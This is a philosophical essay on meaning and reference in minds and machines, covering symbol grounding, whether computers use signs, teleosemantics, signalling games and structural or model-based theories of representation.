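Harnad used the Chinese room to illustrate the symbol grounding problem and added a second example. Suppose you had to learn Chinese as a second language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition would lead you only to more Chinese words. You might still succeed, as people who decipher ancient scripts do, because you could draw on your first language and your experience of the world. But if you had to learn Chinese as your first language from the same dictionary, you would never find out what any of it meant. Harnad thinks a purely symbolic mind would be in this position.

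Harnad defines a symbol system as a set of physical tokens combined according to explicit rules, which are themselves made of tokens. The rules apply to the tokens' shapes, and it must be possible to interpret the whole system systematically. A thermostat doesn't qualify because it only behaves as if it followed the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees" and doesn't contain that rule. Harnad objects that a symbol system's meaning depends on the people who interpret it, as a book's does.

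Harnad proposes to ground the symbols in perception. To tell two horses apart, or judge how alike they are, we need what he calls iconic representations, which are copies of the patterns that objects produce on our senses. To recognise something as a horse, we need a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that reliably distinguish horses from the things we might confuse them with. Neural networks could learn these features from examples and corrections. The symbol "horse" is then the name of that category. Once "horse" and "stripes" are both grounded, a speaker can define "zebra" as a horse with stripes, and someone who has never seen a zebra could then recognise one.

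The zebra example shows how most words could get their reference from a small number of others, and why a dictionary is useful to people who already know some of the words in it. It is harder to explain how "horse" gets its reference. If a network trained on horses also responds to a donkey at dusk, on Harnad's account this is a mistake, because the corrections it received in training separated horses from donkeys. But those corrections came from a teacher who already knew what "horse" meant. This is close to Dretske's appeal to a learning period, and Fodor's objections to that apply here too.

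Rapaport also uses a dictionary as an example, but draws the opposite conclusion. An ordinary English dictionary relates English expressions to other English expressions, and he takes this to show that people can do semantics by relating symbols to symbols.

Rapaport's disagreement with Harnad is smaller than it looks, since Rapaport is willing to limit his claims to computers that have sensors and can move. Both then describe a system in which things in the world cause internal states, and words attach to those states. Harnad insists that the sensory states are not symbols, because their form is not arbitrary, while Rapaport regards them as more marks in the same internal language. This difference matters less to reference than to a theory of how the mind works, because in either case the only link between "horse" and horses is the causal path through the senses.

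### Does a computer use signs?

The American philosopher James Fetzer based his objection on Peirce's idea that a sign stands for something *to* someone. In a passage Rapaport quotes, Fetzer argues that computers manipulate marks on the basis of their shapes, sizes and locations. These features affect what a computer does, but the marks don't stand for anything to the computer. Minds use signs that do stand for things to them, so Fetzer concludes that computers do not have minds.

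Rapaport first points out that Peirce did not think a sign's user had to be a person. In 1908 Peirce defined a sign partly by its effect "upon a person", but explained that he added those words as "a sop to Cerberus" because he despaired of making his broader idea understood. Rapaport then gives three arguments that a computer can use signs.

He credits one of these arguments to Lorenzo Incardona. On this argument, a sign-user is distinguished by having a process that leads from a mark to its interpretant, which for Peirce is typically another sign. An algorithm is a process that leads from an input to an output, so a computer that runs one is interpreting its input. But this makes a pocket calculator a sign-user, and it leaves out the object that the sign stands for. Nöth had already accepted that programs have such a process, and denied only that it relates them to objects.

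Albert Goldfain argues that the marks a computer counts with can stand for numbers to that computer. Suppose it counts by generating a series of private marks, such as b4532, b182 and b9000. The marks mean nothing to someone who doesn't know their order, but the computer can do arithmetic with them and match b4532 with "1" and b182 with "2". This is the most convincing of the three arguments, because a mark's place in the order may be enough to make it stand for a number. It also helps with Rescorla's divisor program, which gave the right answer in base ten and the wrong one in base thirteen. If the machine also counted pebbles with its numerals, it would use "115" for the number of pebbles that "115" means in one base and not the other. But hardly anything besides a number is identified by its place in an order, so the argument doesn't extend easily to horses or hamburgers.

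The last argument is a reply to Fetzer, who denied that a red traffic light could stand for stopping to a computer, as it does to anyone who knows the rules of the road. Rapaport agrees that storing the rules is not enough. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could store such rules and reason about them, but he doesn't think they would mean anything to it. A computer would also have to use the rules to drive. He points out that computers have driven cars, in the Grand Challenge races organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency.

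The example is good, but it isn't clear that it supports syntactic semantics. Rapaport argues that it does, because the car has to turn whatever its sensors detect into internal marks before it can compute with it. But Watson has internal marks too, and could have the same rules in the same form. Unlike Watson, the car is affected by traffic lights and stops at them. If this is what makes the difference, relations among internal symbols are not enough.

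### Is computation in the eye of the beholder?

Rapaport, Harnad and Fetzer all assume that a computer manipulates symbols, as did Searle before he came to doubt it. *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle, 1990) starts from Alan Turing's definition of a computing machine as a device that follows instructions for rewriting 0s and 1s. A real computer has voltages inside it, not 0s and 1s, and engineers treat one voltage as 0 and another as 1. The same computation could therefore run on water pipes, cats and mice, or trained pigeons, as philosophers had often pointed out.

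Searle thought they should have been worried. A carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect, so nobody says you can build one out of pigeons. A computer only needs states that someone can treat as 0s and 1s, and almost anything has those. He argued that the molecules in the wall behind him move in so many ways that some pattern in their movements must match the structure of WordStar, a word-processing program of the time. So by the standard definition the wall is running WordStar, and if it is big enough, it is running every program, including any that the brain runs.

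Searle admits that a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. It could require, for example, that one state of the program cause the next and that people be able to control the machine. The pattern in the wall meets neither requirement, since it would not change in the right way if somebody pressed a different key. His deeper complaint is that something has a syntax only relative to an observer who treats it as having one, whereas a physical property like mass does not depend on an observer. If so, Rapaport's theory cannot explain meaning by relations among symbols, because those relations exist only for someone who already understands symbols.

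Many philosophers and scientists accept the related claim that a physical process counts as a computation only if it represents something. Mark Sprevak calls this the received view and defends it. Dewhurst, in *Rejecting the Received View*, argues that this view makes computation depend on an observer, and discusses Sprevak's example of an electronic component with two inputs and one output, each at either 0 or 5 volts.

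| Input a | Input b | Output | Reading 5 V as 1 and 0 V as 0 | Reading 5 V as 0 and 0 V as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

On the first reading, the component computes AND, since it gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. On the second, it computes OR, since it gives 0 only when both inputs are 0. Sprevak concludes that we need to know what the voltages represent before we can say what the component computes. Dewhurst agrees that nothing in the component determines whether it is an AND gate or an OR gate. He concludes that if computing requires representing, then what a machine computes depends on the people who assign the 1s and 0s.

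His alternative is Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account, on which a computer has parts that process strings of digits. Two states count as the same digit if every processor of a given type treats them the same way. A voltage is itself a digit, not a representation of one, so nobody has to interpret it. The component computes whatever the first three columns of the table describe, and it becomes an AND gate or an OR gate only when somebody labels the voltages. A plaster wall has no parts that process others in this way, so the account also seems to avoid the conclusion that the wall runs WordStar.

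Dewhurst accepts that this has some odd consequences. If a chess-playing machine and a machine that predicts share prices worked the same way internally, they would be performing the same computation. Two machines that did the same sum, one with marbles and one with electrical signals, might be performing different computations. Sprevak has objected that computer scientists would not describe the machines this way. Dewhurst replies that experts intuitively confuse what a machine computes with what people use it for.

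Piccinini's case against the received view is incomplete, as he says himself. It depends on the claim that only an observer can give a machine's states their content, which he supports with Dennett's vending machine. Someone who thinks that a natural history can give a state its content would reject that claim. But if Piccinini is right about computation, Searle is wrong to say that a computer's syntax depends on an observer. Rapaport can then treat the relations among internal marks as physical facts, though they don't determine what the marks mean, just as the voltages don't determine whether the component computes AND or OR. But if computation does require representation, Rapaport can't use it to explain representation without circularity.

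Schweizer would give up the attempt to find meaning in relations among internal symbols. He agrees with Searle that symbol manipulation can't capture the content of thoughts, but he concludes that content isn't essential to the mind, whereas Searle concludes that the mind is more than symbol manipulation. A program runs the same way whatever anyone takes its symbols to mean, so Schweizer thinks a computational psychology should describe the processes that lead from input to behaviour without appealing to content. He still allows for internal structures that stand in for parts of the surroundings, such as a map an animal uses to find its way. But it is hard to say what makes such a map inaccurate without saying which place it is a map of.

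### What "symbol" means

In *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality*, Horst (1996) argues that the trouble has less to do with computers than with the word "symbol". His target is the theory, due mainly to Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, that thoughts have meaning because they involve mental symbols that have meaning. According to Horst, when we call something a meaningful symbol, we are partly saying that people have certain conventions and intentions about it. This applies to its form as well as its meaning, since a curved stroke is a letter p only because people have a convention that there is such a letter. But conventions and intentions depend on people's thoughts, so the theory is circular, because it explains thoughts by symbols that depend on thoughts.

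Fodor recognized that public languages are conventional and that the language of thought can't be, but he wrote in 1975 that he found it hard to care whether both kinds of representation are representations in the same sense. Horst thinks the question matters. Logicians and computer scientists have shown how a machine can handle symbols in ways that respect their meanings, but only for symbols whose meanings come from conventions. If mental symbols are symbols only by analogy, then Fodor has to explain separately how their meanings could fit with what causes what in the brain.

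This objection applies less to Rapaport than to Fodor, because Rapaport prefers to speak of "marks" that have no meaning of their own. He requires only that they keep a fairly constant shape and that something can recognise them again. A processor that responds to every 5-volt signal in the same way meets that requirement without any conventions. But once he says that some marks represent ice cubes, he needs a sense of "represent" that doesn't depend on conventions either. Horst argues that a causal theory like Fodor's cannot provide one. He doesn't think this is a problem for psychologists who use computer models, because they need only describe how mental processes work. They can call the parts of their models symbols if they don't draw conclusions from the word.

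### Smith's account of computing

Brian Cantwell Smith, who had defined computers by our practice of treating their parts as symbols, later developed a fuller view in *Computational Reflections*. He argues that computing is an interplay of meaning and mechanism, and that describing mechanisms alone can't tell us what it is. People describe what computers do, such as adding numbers, solving equations and scheduling workers' shifts, in terms of what their states mean. Computers operate on numerals, not numbers, so Smith calls them numeral crunchers. Even the difference between a program and its data depends on interpretation. Changing either one in a computer's memory changes the computer's behaviour, and nothing in the bits shows which change was to the program and which was to the data.

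Smith also applies this to the limits of what computers can do. Turing's work led to the result that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. This result assumes a reasonable way of writing programs down. If programs could be written in any way at all, people could begin each one with a 1 if it stops and a 0 if it doesn't, and a very simple machine could read off the answer. Smith concludes that such limits come from how mechanisms represent things, not from the mathematics alone.

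Smith's later view, like his earlier definition, makes it circular to use computers to explain meaning. Piccinini and Dewhurst would reply that they can adequately describe a gate by its voltages. Smith could agree, but say that this describes a machine without explaining what makes it a computer. The two sides disagree partly about what to call "computation". But neither gives Rapaport the kind of computation he needs, one that produces meaning without presupposing it.

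Smith also thinks that reference is unlike the relations that mechanisms depend on. A cause has to reach its effect, so a barrier can block it, but no barrier can block reference. A program that simulates traffic in Bangalore would still do so if someone ran it inside a lead vault. He concludes that what happens inside a machine, or at its edges, can never fully account for what the machine's symbols are about. The vault example is a strong argument against any theory on which a symbol is about whatever is affecting it now. It is weaker against theories that appeal to the past, because the program might still be about Bangalore thanks to the people who wrote it and the traffic data they collected there before it was put in the vault.

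## The view that a symbol means what it was selected to track

If a traffic program in a lead vault is still about Bangalore, that must be because of its history. A theory of meaning then has to specify which part of that history matters. Defenders of teleosemantics think the part that matters is selection. They hold that a symbol means whatever it was kept for tracking, whether by natural selection, learning or some similar process. The American philosopher Ruth Millikan set out the best-known version in a 1984 book, and the British philosopher David Papineau published a related one the same year.

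### What a signal is for

Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping is their function. Teleosemanticists usually explain the difference by history. Animals have hearts today because pumping blood helped their ancestors survive and breed, while the noise contributed nothing. A heart too damaged to pump still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did. So something can fail to perform its function even if nobody intended it to have one.

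Millikan treats a sign as a message between a producer that makes it and a consumer that responds to it, each adapted to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) illustrates this with beavers. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and beavers nearby dive for cover. On Millikan's view, the slap means whatever had to be true on the past occasions when diving in response to a slap helped beavers survive. There had to be danger at the place and time of the slap, so that is what a slap means.

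If a beaver slaps the water because a branch fell in, the others dive needlessly. The slap still means danger, but it is false. Dretske's early theory could not allow for false signals, because it held that a slap carries the information that there is danger only if it guarantees that there is danger. Millikan requires only that slaps coincided with danger often enough for the habit to benefit beavers.

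A symbol need not be right most of the time to be selected for tracking something. Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and respond by running into trees, looking up or looking down. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) supposes, without claiming that it is true of real monkeys, that clouds and aeroplanes set off most eagle calls. Looking up unnecessarily does little harm, and missing an eagle can be fatal, so selection could favour monkeys that often call by mistake. The call would still mean "eagle", because looking up helps only when an eagle is there. Similarly, sperm are for fertilising eggs, although nearly all of them die without doing so.

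Papineau states a general rule. Suppose a consumer responds to a representation R with behaviour B, and the consumer's function is to bring about an end E. Then R represents the condition C under which B will bring about E.

He also uses this rule to stop the regress of interpreters. The monkey that hears the call and looks up interprets it as meaning "eagle" only in the sense that she acts in a way that is appropriate when an eagle is near. She doesn't need a thought about eagles whose content would then need explaining.

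Selection can't have favoured every meaningful sign separately, since many signs are new. A honey bee's dance shows other bees the direction and distance of nectar, and a bee may dance for a distance and direction that no bee has danced for before. Millikan argues that selection favoured a rule that matches dances with places, and that the new dance gets its meaning from this rule. Papineau applies this idea to the thought that old tables make good toothpicks, which he doubts anyone had before he wrote it down. The thought gets its meaning from its concepts and how they are combined. Nobody has a gene for thinking about tables, so he suggests that the concept of a table acquired its function through learning, in which a person keeps the responses that work and drops those that don't. This leaves open whether training a language model is selection of this kind.

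Critics object that selection rewards usefulness rather than truth. For example, people may be more enterprising if they overestimate how much others admire them. Papineau replies that such a belief has two functions. It raises morale, which it can do even when false, and it guides action, which requires it to be true. For example, someone who enters a popularity contest to win $100 needs to be right about her popularity.

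### The frog's mistake, if it is one

A frog snaps its tongue at small, dark things that move past it. These are usually flies, but it will also snap at a pellet. Fodor asked what the brain signal that triggers the snap means. The frog is wrong about the pellet if the signal means "fly", but right if it means "small, dark, moving thing". Suppose that where the frog's ancestors lived, every fly was a small, dark, moving thing and every such thing was a fly. Then snapping at either would have helped them equally, so Fodor thought that a history of selection could not determine which of the two the signal means.

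Teleosemanticists think that selection can settle what a frog's visual signal means when the frog snaps at a fly, but they disagree about the answer. Millikan's answer is "frog food", because ancestral frogs benefited from snapping only when they caught something nutritious. Papineau's is "flying insect". He accepts that a frog gains nothing from an insect it fails to digest, but argues that digestion is the stomach's job, and that the system controlling the tongue has done its job once it has caught the insect. Karen Neander's answer is "small, dark and moving", because a frog's eyes cannot detect whether something is nutritious, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had.

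On Neander's account, the frog makes no mistake about the pellet, though it can still make others. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, may lunge at an experimenter's hand or at its own legs, and its signal is then false. Neander thinks her account fits the way vision scientists explain what frogs see. She has to explain why the signal isn't about the light that reaches the frog's eye, since frogs responded to that too. She answers that selection favoured responding to the light because this was a way of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

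Millikan's answer faces a similar problem about how specific the signal's meaning is. An infected fly would not have helped an ancestral frog, nor would a healthy one if a crow was waiting beside it, so it seems the signal should mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that nothing reaching the frog's eye carries information about infections or crows, so its visual system cannot have the function of tracking them. This seems right about crows but less clearly right about infection. A fly's appearance indicates that it is probably food and, if most flies are healthy, that it is probably healthy food.

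The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a case that seems to favour Neander. The snorf, who are bad at climbing, hunt simple creatures called kimu at dawn. A mutation lets some kimu detect red and makes them like approaching it. They climb hills to see the sunrise, so they escape the snorf and have more offspring. Millikan's theory implies that their new brain state means something like "no snorf here", though a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk up to a red flag even in a crowd of snorf.

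Papineau thinks this reading looks absurd only because readers imagine that the kimu see colours as people do. If their sensitivity to red only led them uphill at dawn, "no snorf here" would be a reasonable reading. If it also helped them to find apples and avoid blood, only redness would explain all these successes. This suggestion is useful because it explains how meanings could be more definite in people than in frogs. Someone who uses the word "fly" when cooking, fishing and studying insects needs a meaning that fits all three activities, and "small dark moving thing" does not.

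Some rival meanings, such as "undetached rabbit part" for "rabbit", would still fit however many times the word was used. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the consensus seems to be that nobody has convincingly solved the frog problem yet. Dennett sees no need for a solution and would leave the frog's signal without an exact meaning. That seems harmless for frogs, since nothing they do depends on the answer, but it is harder to accept for what people say.

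### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys him as he stands in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy, and nobody notices a difference. Davidson thought that Swampman does not recognise the friends, because "it never cognized anything in the first place", and that its words mean nothing. Millikan had described a similar double in 1984 and concluded that it would have no beliefs, hopes or fears, because it had no evolutionary history.

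Many people find it hard to accept that Swampman has no beliefs. Papineau points out that if Swampman puts lobster pots in a bay because of a state we would ordinarily call a belief that there are lobsters there, we can predict that he will catch some if there are. We use beliefs for this sort of explanation, and we can give it without mentioning his past.

Millikan, in *On Swampkinds* (1996), first considers whether the dispute is only about words, like the one William James described over whether a man who walks round a tree also goes round a squirrel on it that keeps moving so that its stomach always faces him. She argues that it is about more than words. Scientists can learn about most people by studying a few because human beings are copies of copies from a common stock, which selection keeps roughly uniform. Swampman resembles Davidson because their molecules are arranged alike, but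 no such process connects him with anybody else, so human psychology doesn't cover him. His brain also has no function, so it can't work well or badly, and Millikan concludes that he thinks neither truly nor falsely.

Papineau prefers to treat teleosemantics as a discovery about the actual world, like the discovery that water is H₂O, so an imaginary Swampman with beliefs threatens the theory no more than an imaginary kind of water threatens chemistry. He accepts that a real Swampman would refute it. But he thinks that every system that represents anything has a history of selection, because such complicated and useful structures do not arise by chance.

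This defence weakens the theory, because if Swampman would have beliefs, then something other than selection makes a state a representation. Selection would only be how representation came about, and perhaps a good guide to it. Other philosophers, such as Bence Nanay, avoid the problem by defining functions without reference to history. On Nanay's view, roughly, a trait's function is to do whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman's states would then have content from the start, but critics have attacked this account of functions.

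Intuitions about Swampman also vary from case to case more than the dispute suggests. It is natural to say that he sees the tree in front of him, but much less natural to say that he refers to Davidson's oldest friend when he first utters her name, since nothing has ever connected him with her. History may matter more for names than for perception.

### A code that nobody chose

In a 1969 book on convention, David Lewis described a simple case of meaning. A sender can see the state of the world and a receiver can't. The sender sends a signal, the receiver acts on it, and both benefit if the act suits the state. Lewis wanted to show how a convention could exist without people first agreeing on it in words. Brian Skyrms later studied how creatures without the foresight Lewis assumed could arrive at such a convention by evolution or by trial and error.

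Suppose the weather is hot or cold, the sender can send signal A or B, and the receiver can dress warmly or lightly. The sender could always send the same signal or use a different one for each kind of weather, which gives four fixed policies. The receiver also has four, so there are sixteen combinations. Two of these always succeed, two always fail, and the other twelve succeed half the time if hot and cold are equally common. The two successful combinations work equally well, though one uses A for hot and B for cold and the other does the reverse.

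The writer Zack Davis turned the game into a short program, following Skyrms. Each agent has a table of weights, all starting at 1. The sender's table has a weight for each pairing of weather and signal, and the receiver's has one for each pairing of signal and act. In every round the program picks Hot or Cold with equal probability, then the sender chooses a signal and the receiver an act, each at random in proportion to the weights. If the act suits the weather, both agents add 1 to the weights for the choices they just made. Otherwise the weights stay the same.

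The first steps work like this:

1. In the first Cold round, the sender is equally likely to send A or B. Whichever it sends, the receiver bundles up with probability 1/2, so the chance of success is 1/2.
2. Suppose the sender sends B and the receiver bundles up. The weights for Cold with B and for B with bundling up both rise to 2.
3. In the next Cold round, if nothing else has changed, the sender sends B with probability 2/3, and the receiver then bundles up with probability 2/3. The sender sends A with probability 1/3, and the receiver then bundles up with probability 1/2. The chance of success is (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 11/18, or about 0.61.

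The same success lowers the chance of success in a Hot round from 1/2 to 5/12, because the receiver now tends to bundle up on receiving B, while the sender is still equally likely to send either signal in hot weather. The average over both kinds of weather rises only from 0.5 to about 0.51. But three out of five successes in Hot rounds will now use A, which leaves B for cold weather. If the next success is a Hot round that uses A, the chance of success becomes 5/9 in either kind of weather. An accident in the first rewarded round makes one of the two conventions slightly more likely, and later successes tend to strengthen it.

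Davis ran the program twice, for 10,000 rounds each time, and these were the final weights:

| Sender's pairing | Receiver's pairing | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot with A | A with strip down | 4,918 | 11 |
| Hot with B | B with strip down | 1 | 4,879 |
| Cold with A | A with bundle up | 3 | 4,955 |
| Cold with B | B with bundle up | 5,019 | 1 |

In the first run, the agents came to use A for hot weather and B for cold, and in the second they did the reverse. Davis reports 9,941 rewarded rounds in the first run, but that is the total of the sender's weights, which includes four points present at the start, so the correct figure is 9,937. The second run had 9,842, partly because the agents succeeded ten times using A for hot weather before the opposite convention took over.

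Davis claims that this is where meaning comes from. The program does show that a signal can become paired with a state without anyone choosing the pairing, which a programmer can't show by typing in a table for HOT. It also allows for mistaken signals. If the sender in the first run sends B on a hot day, the receiver will probably bundle up, and the agents will get no reward.

But Davis did decide what counts as success, in a line of the program that matches stripping down with Hot and bundling up with Cold. For an animal, no one would have to decide this, because an animal that responded wrongly could freeze to death. Davis also points out that the names in the program, like those in LUNAR, make no difference to what the machine does. So the signals are connected with values in the computer's memory, but only Davis's description connects those values with the weather.

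The program also allows a version of Swampman. Suppose a memory fault fills the tables of a fresh copy with the final weights from the first run, so that the copy behaves just as the original would. According to Papineau, signalling theorists such as Lewis and Skyrms need only the present pattern, in which B prompts an act that serves the receiver when it is cold. They can say that B means the same in the copy as in the original. A teleosemanticist who relies on learning has to say that B means nothing in the copy until its agents have had some successes of their own.

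### "It is cold" or "bundle up"?

Davis doubted that B in the first run means "it is cold". That reading describes the signal from the sender's point of view, and one could equally read B as the order "bundle up". An animal's alarm call raises the same question, since it might mean either "a predator is near" or "run!"

We can't settle this from the final weights, because the sender's four numbers are the same as the receiver's. Each rewarded round adds 1 to the weight linking the weather to the signal and 1 to the weight linking that signal to the act that suits the weather. B is therefore tied equally to Cold and to bundling up.

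In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) uses a grocery list to explain the difference between describing and directing. If a shopping list doesn't match what is in the bag, the shopper has bought the wrong things, but if an inventory of the bag doesn't match, the list is wrong. She proposes that some representations describe and direct at once, and names them after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

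B fits this description well. It is supposed to match the weather, and the receiver's act is supposed to match it. A receiver could separate the two jobs only if it could do different things with the same signal. For example, if its goal were sometimes to go outside and sometimes to keep ice from melting, "it is cold" would be useful for both purposes and "bundle up" for only one. Papineau makes the same point about the kimu. The night-shift worker's word "hot" is a description partly because she can use it when deciding about a coat, an ice cream or a car's radiator.

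### Why the map is about the territory

Abram Demski, a researcher who writes on AI alignment, came to teleosemantics from the common comparison of beliefs to maps. Demski (2023) argues in *Teleosemantics!* that this comparison does not explain what makes a belief be about something. Paper maps have meaning because people who already have beliefs draw and read them. If beliefs are maps too, they seem to need readers with beliefs of their own, and so on without end.

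Demski raises several objections to the obvious reply that a map matches its territory whether or not anyone reads it. Many things match by accident without being about each other. Matching also makes error hard to explain. A blindfolded woman who thinks she is in London when she is in Paris may have a detailed picture of her surroundings that is completely wrong. Her other, truer beliefs might still determine what the picture is about, but then the meaning of each belief would depend on how well all the others fit.

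Another objection is that a match has no direction. Information theorists measure how much one thing tells us about another by their mutual information. For the weather w and the signal s it is

I = Σ p(w, s) log₂ [p(w, s) / (p(w) p(s))],

where the sum runs over all combinations of weather and signal. Under a perfect convention, Hot always comes with A and Cold with B, and each combination has probability 1/2. Each then contributes 1/2 × log₂ 2, so the total is one bit. Swapping w and s leaves the formula unchanged, so the weather carries exactly as much information about the signal as the signal carries about the weather. Yet the signal is about the weather, and the weather isn't about the signal.

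Demski's solution is that a symbol means whatever a process has optimised it to reflect accurately. The process adjusts the map to fit the territory, not the territory to fit the map. In Davis's program, for instance, rewards change which signal the sender sends in cold weather, but they don't affect the weather. This explains the asymmetry that mutual information leaves out, but only for descriptions. When a reader pointed out that people change the world to fit commands, Demski agreed that a full account should cover commands as well.

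### Keeping hold of a hidden sun

Demski identifies this idea with "reference maintenance", the work a system does to keep a symbol matched to what it is about. When a laptop's battery indicator reads 84%, that figure carries information about the program that displays it, a number in memory, measurements of current, and the charge left in the battery. Engineers have built in corrections for drift and noise that keep the figure close to the true charge. If a sensor becomes unreliable and a correction compensates, the link between figure and sensor changes to preserve the link between figure and charge. This is a reason to say that the figure is about the charge and not the sensor, and it improves on theories that mention only causes.

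Demski also sees the idea in Brian Cantwell Smith's book *On the Origin of Objects*. *The middle distance* (Keer, 2019) describes Smith's example of an imaginary "super-sunflower" that grows among redwoods. In Smith's story, an ordinary sunflower turns with the sun but stops or droops when a tree blocks the light. The super-sunflower keeps turning at about a quarter of a degree a minute, with no sunlight to guide it, so it more or less faces the sun when the sun reappears. Smith calls this "non-effective tracking" and regards it as a forerunner of meaning.

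The example illustrates that a representation needs some independence from what it represents. The metal strip in a thermostat lacks this independence because it has to bend as the room warms up. Smith makes the same point with a computer that stores a 32-bit word together with a count of the ones in it, say 19. If stray radiation flips a bit, the count stays at 19, and the mismatch reveals the error. If the count always changed with the word, it would be useless as a check.

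The super-sunflower can also be wrong. If a gardener turns its pot while the sun is hidden, the plant will keep turning and face the wrong way. The frog problem still arises, because the plant could be tracking either the sun or the place where bright light will next appear. Keer notes that Smith himself considers such cases too simple for genuine content, which he thinks requires more elaborate patterns of contact and separation.

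### Does "optimised to reflect" assume what it explains?

Readers of Demski's post raised two objections to its definition. One thought the definition relied heavily on the word "reflect", which looked much like the correspondence Demski had criticised. Another asked about the optimiser. If the concept of thermodynamics means what physicists shaped it to mean, then explaining it requires looking at the physicists' goals, which are also about something, so the regress of map-readers would return. Someone replied that some optimisation doesn't need a mind.

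The reply is correct about natural selection and Davis's weights, and it answers the second objection if all the optimising minds were themselves shaped by mindless processes. The first objection is more serious. Demski explains a fit between map and territory as high mutual information that someone can decode through "some specific intended correspondence". "Intended" implies a mind, and the choice of correspondence is the very thing a theory of reference has to explain.

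The definition also doesn't quite fit the simplest cases. Davis's program rewards the agents only when the receiver's act suits the weather, and accurate signals are a means to this. Demski sees a similar difficulty in people. If someone always chose her words for their effects, she would never be optimising them for accuracy, so they would have no meaning. Demski doubts that this follows, because such a speaker might still aim at accuracy as a means to cooperating with others. But lies are a real problem for the definition. The night-shift worker's lying colleague chose the word HOT to make her leave her coat behind, not to be accurate. Demski answers that words also have meanings in a linguistic community, whose members enforce them.

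Millikan's version avoids the word "reflect". On her account, "hot" gets its meaning from past occasions when hearers acted on the word and succeeded because it was hot. One lie doesn't change that history, so the colleague's note is false. This explains the word's meaning without mentioning anyone's intentions or requiring a correspondence that somebody has picked out in advance.

This view still depends on what counts as explaining a success. When a frog thrives, "it caught a fly" and "it caught something nutritious" are both good explanations, and biologists, cooks and fishermen might prefer different ones. Putnam argued against Fodor that people choose among causes according to their interests. If the same is true of explanations, the teleosemanticist has removed the need for a map-reader but still needs someone to decide which explanation counts.

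## The view that the mind refers by building models of the world

A frog's signal could mean "fly" or "small, dark, moving thing" partly because the frog does only one thing with it. A mark on a map has to fit with all the other marks, which leaves less room for rival meanings. The philosopher Frank Ramsey described beliefs as maps by which we steer, and many philosophers and psychologists have since proposed that minds refer to things by building models of them. In 2018 Gualtiero Piccinini saw "an emerging consensus" in favour of this kind of view (quoted in Artiga 2026, *Understanding Structural Representations*).

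Models can do things that single signals can't. Someone with a map can plan a route that nobody has taken before, whereas an alarm call prompts only the response it has always prompted. A map can also be wrong in a definite way, because if the cartographer has put one town in the wrong place, the rest of the map still shows which town it is and how far off the dot is. The view might even pass the regress test, if a creature could steer by an inner map without an inner reader to understand it. Demski doubted this, complaining that paper maps mean something only because people read them.

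### Three towns and three dots

Suppose town A is 30 km from town B, B is 40 km from C, and A is 50 km from C. A cartographer who knows only these distances draws three dots, a, b and c, with a 3 cm from b, b 4 cm from c, and a 5 cm from c. Each centimetre stands for 10 km.

A traveller wants to know how close a straight railway from A to C would pass to B. She rules a line from a to c on the map and finds that its nearest point to b is 2.4 cm from b and 1.8 cm from a. She predicts that the railway would come closest to B 18 km from A, where it would be 24 km from the town. The cartographer never measured either distance on the land. The prediction is right because paper and land share the same geometry over such a small area. The same method would go wrong on a map of a whole continent, because no flat sheet can preserve all the distances on a round earth.

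Artiga states the definition that lies behind this. Philosophers call the items that do the representing, in this case the dots, vehicles. Let V be a relation between vehicles and H a relation between things in the world. The two sets have a structural correspondence if some function f pairs each vehicle with a thing, leaving no thing out, so that for any two vehicles

V(vᵢ, vⱼ) if and only if H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)).

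For example, V could be "less than 4.5 cm apart" and H "less than 45 km apart". Dots a and b are less than 4.5 cm apart, and A and B are less than 45 km apart. Dots a and c are more than 4.5 cm apart, and A and C are more than 45 km apart. The condition holds for every other distance too, as long as each centimetre between dots corresponds to 10 km. A structural representation is one that works because of a correspondence like this.

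The distances also limit which dot can stand for which town. There are six ways to pair three dots with three towns, but only one preserves the distances. Dot b is the only one that is 3 cm from one dot and 4 cm from the other, so it must stand for B, and similar reasoning pairs a with A and c with C. If the labels had rubbed off the map, anyone who knew the distances between the towns could put them back. But if the towns were all 40 km apart and the dots all 4 cm apart, all six pairings would preserve the distances, so measuring would not show which dot stood for which town.

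So relations can help fix reference, which is an advantage over a single signal. They do so here only because we already know that the dots stand for these three towns and that centimetres stand for kilometres. Any other three places the same distances apart would fit the map equally well. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a much more general form of this difficulty.

### Craik's machines and Johnson-Laird's mental models

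The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that the brain works by modelling. He divided reasoning into three steps. People translate outside events into words, numbers or other symbols, derive further symbols from these, and then translate the results back into events, for instance by building a bridge from a design.

Craik pointed out that machines already modelled physical processes. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor was an arrangement of pulleys on levers that looked nothing like the sea, but it combined oscillations of different frequencies to produce a movement that closely followed the height of the tide. Craik said that such a machine has a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates. Engineers use models because they are cheaper and quicker than the real thing, which is why the designers of the liner *Queen Mary* tested a model in a tank.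 An animal that carried a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions in its head could likewise try out a dangerous action without suffering the consequences.

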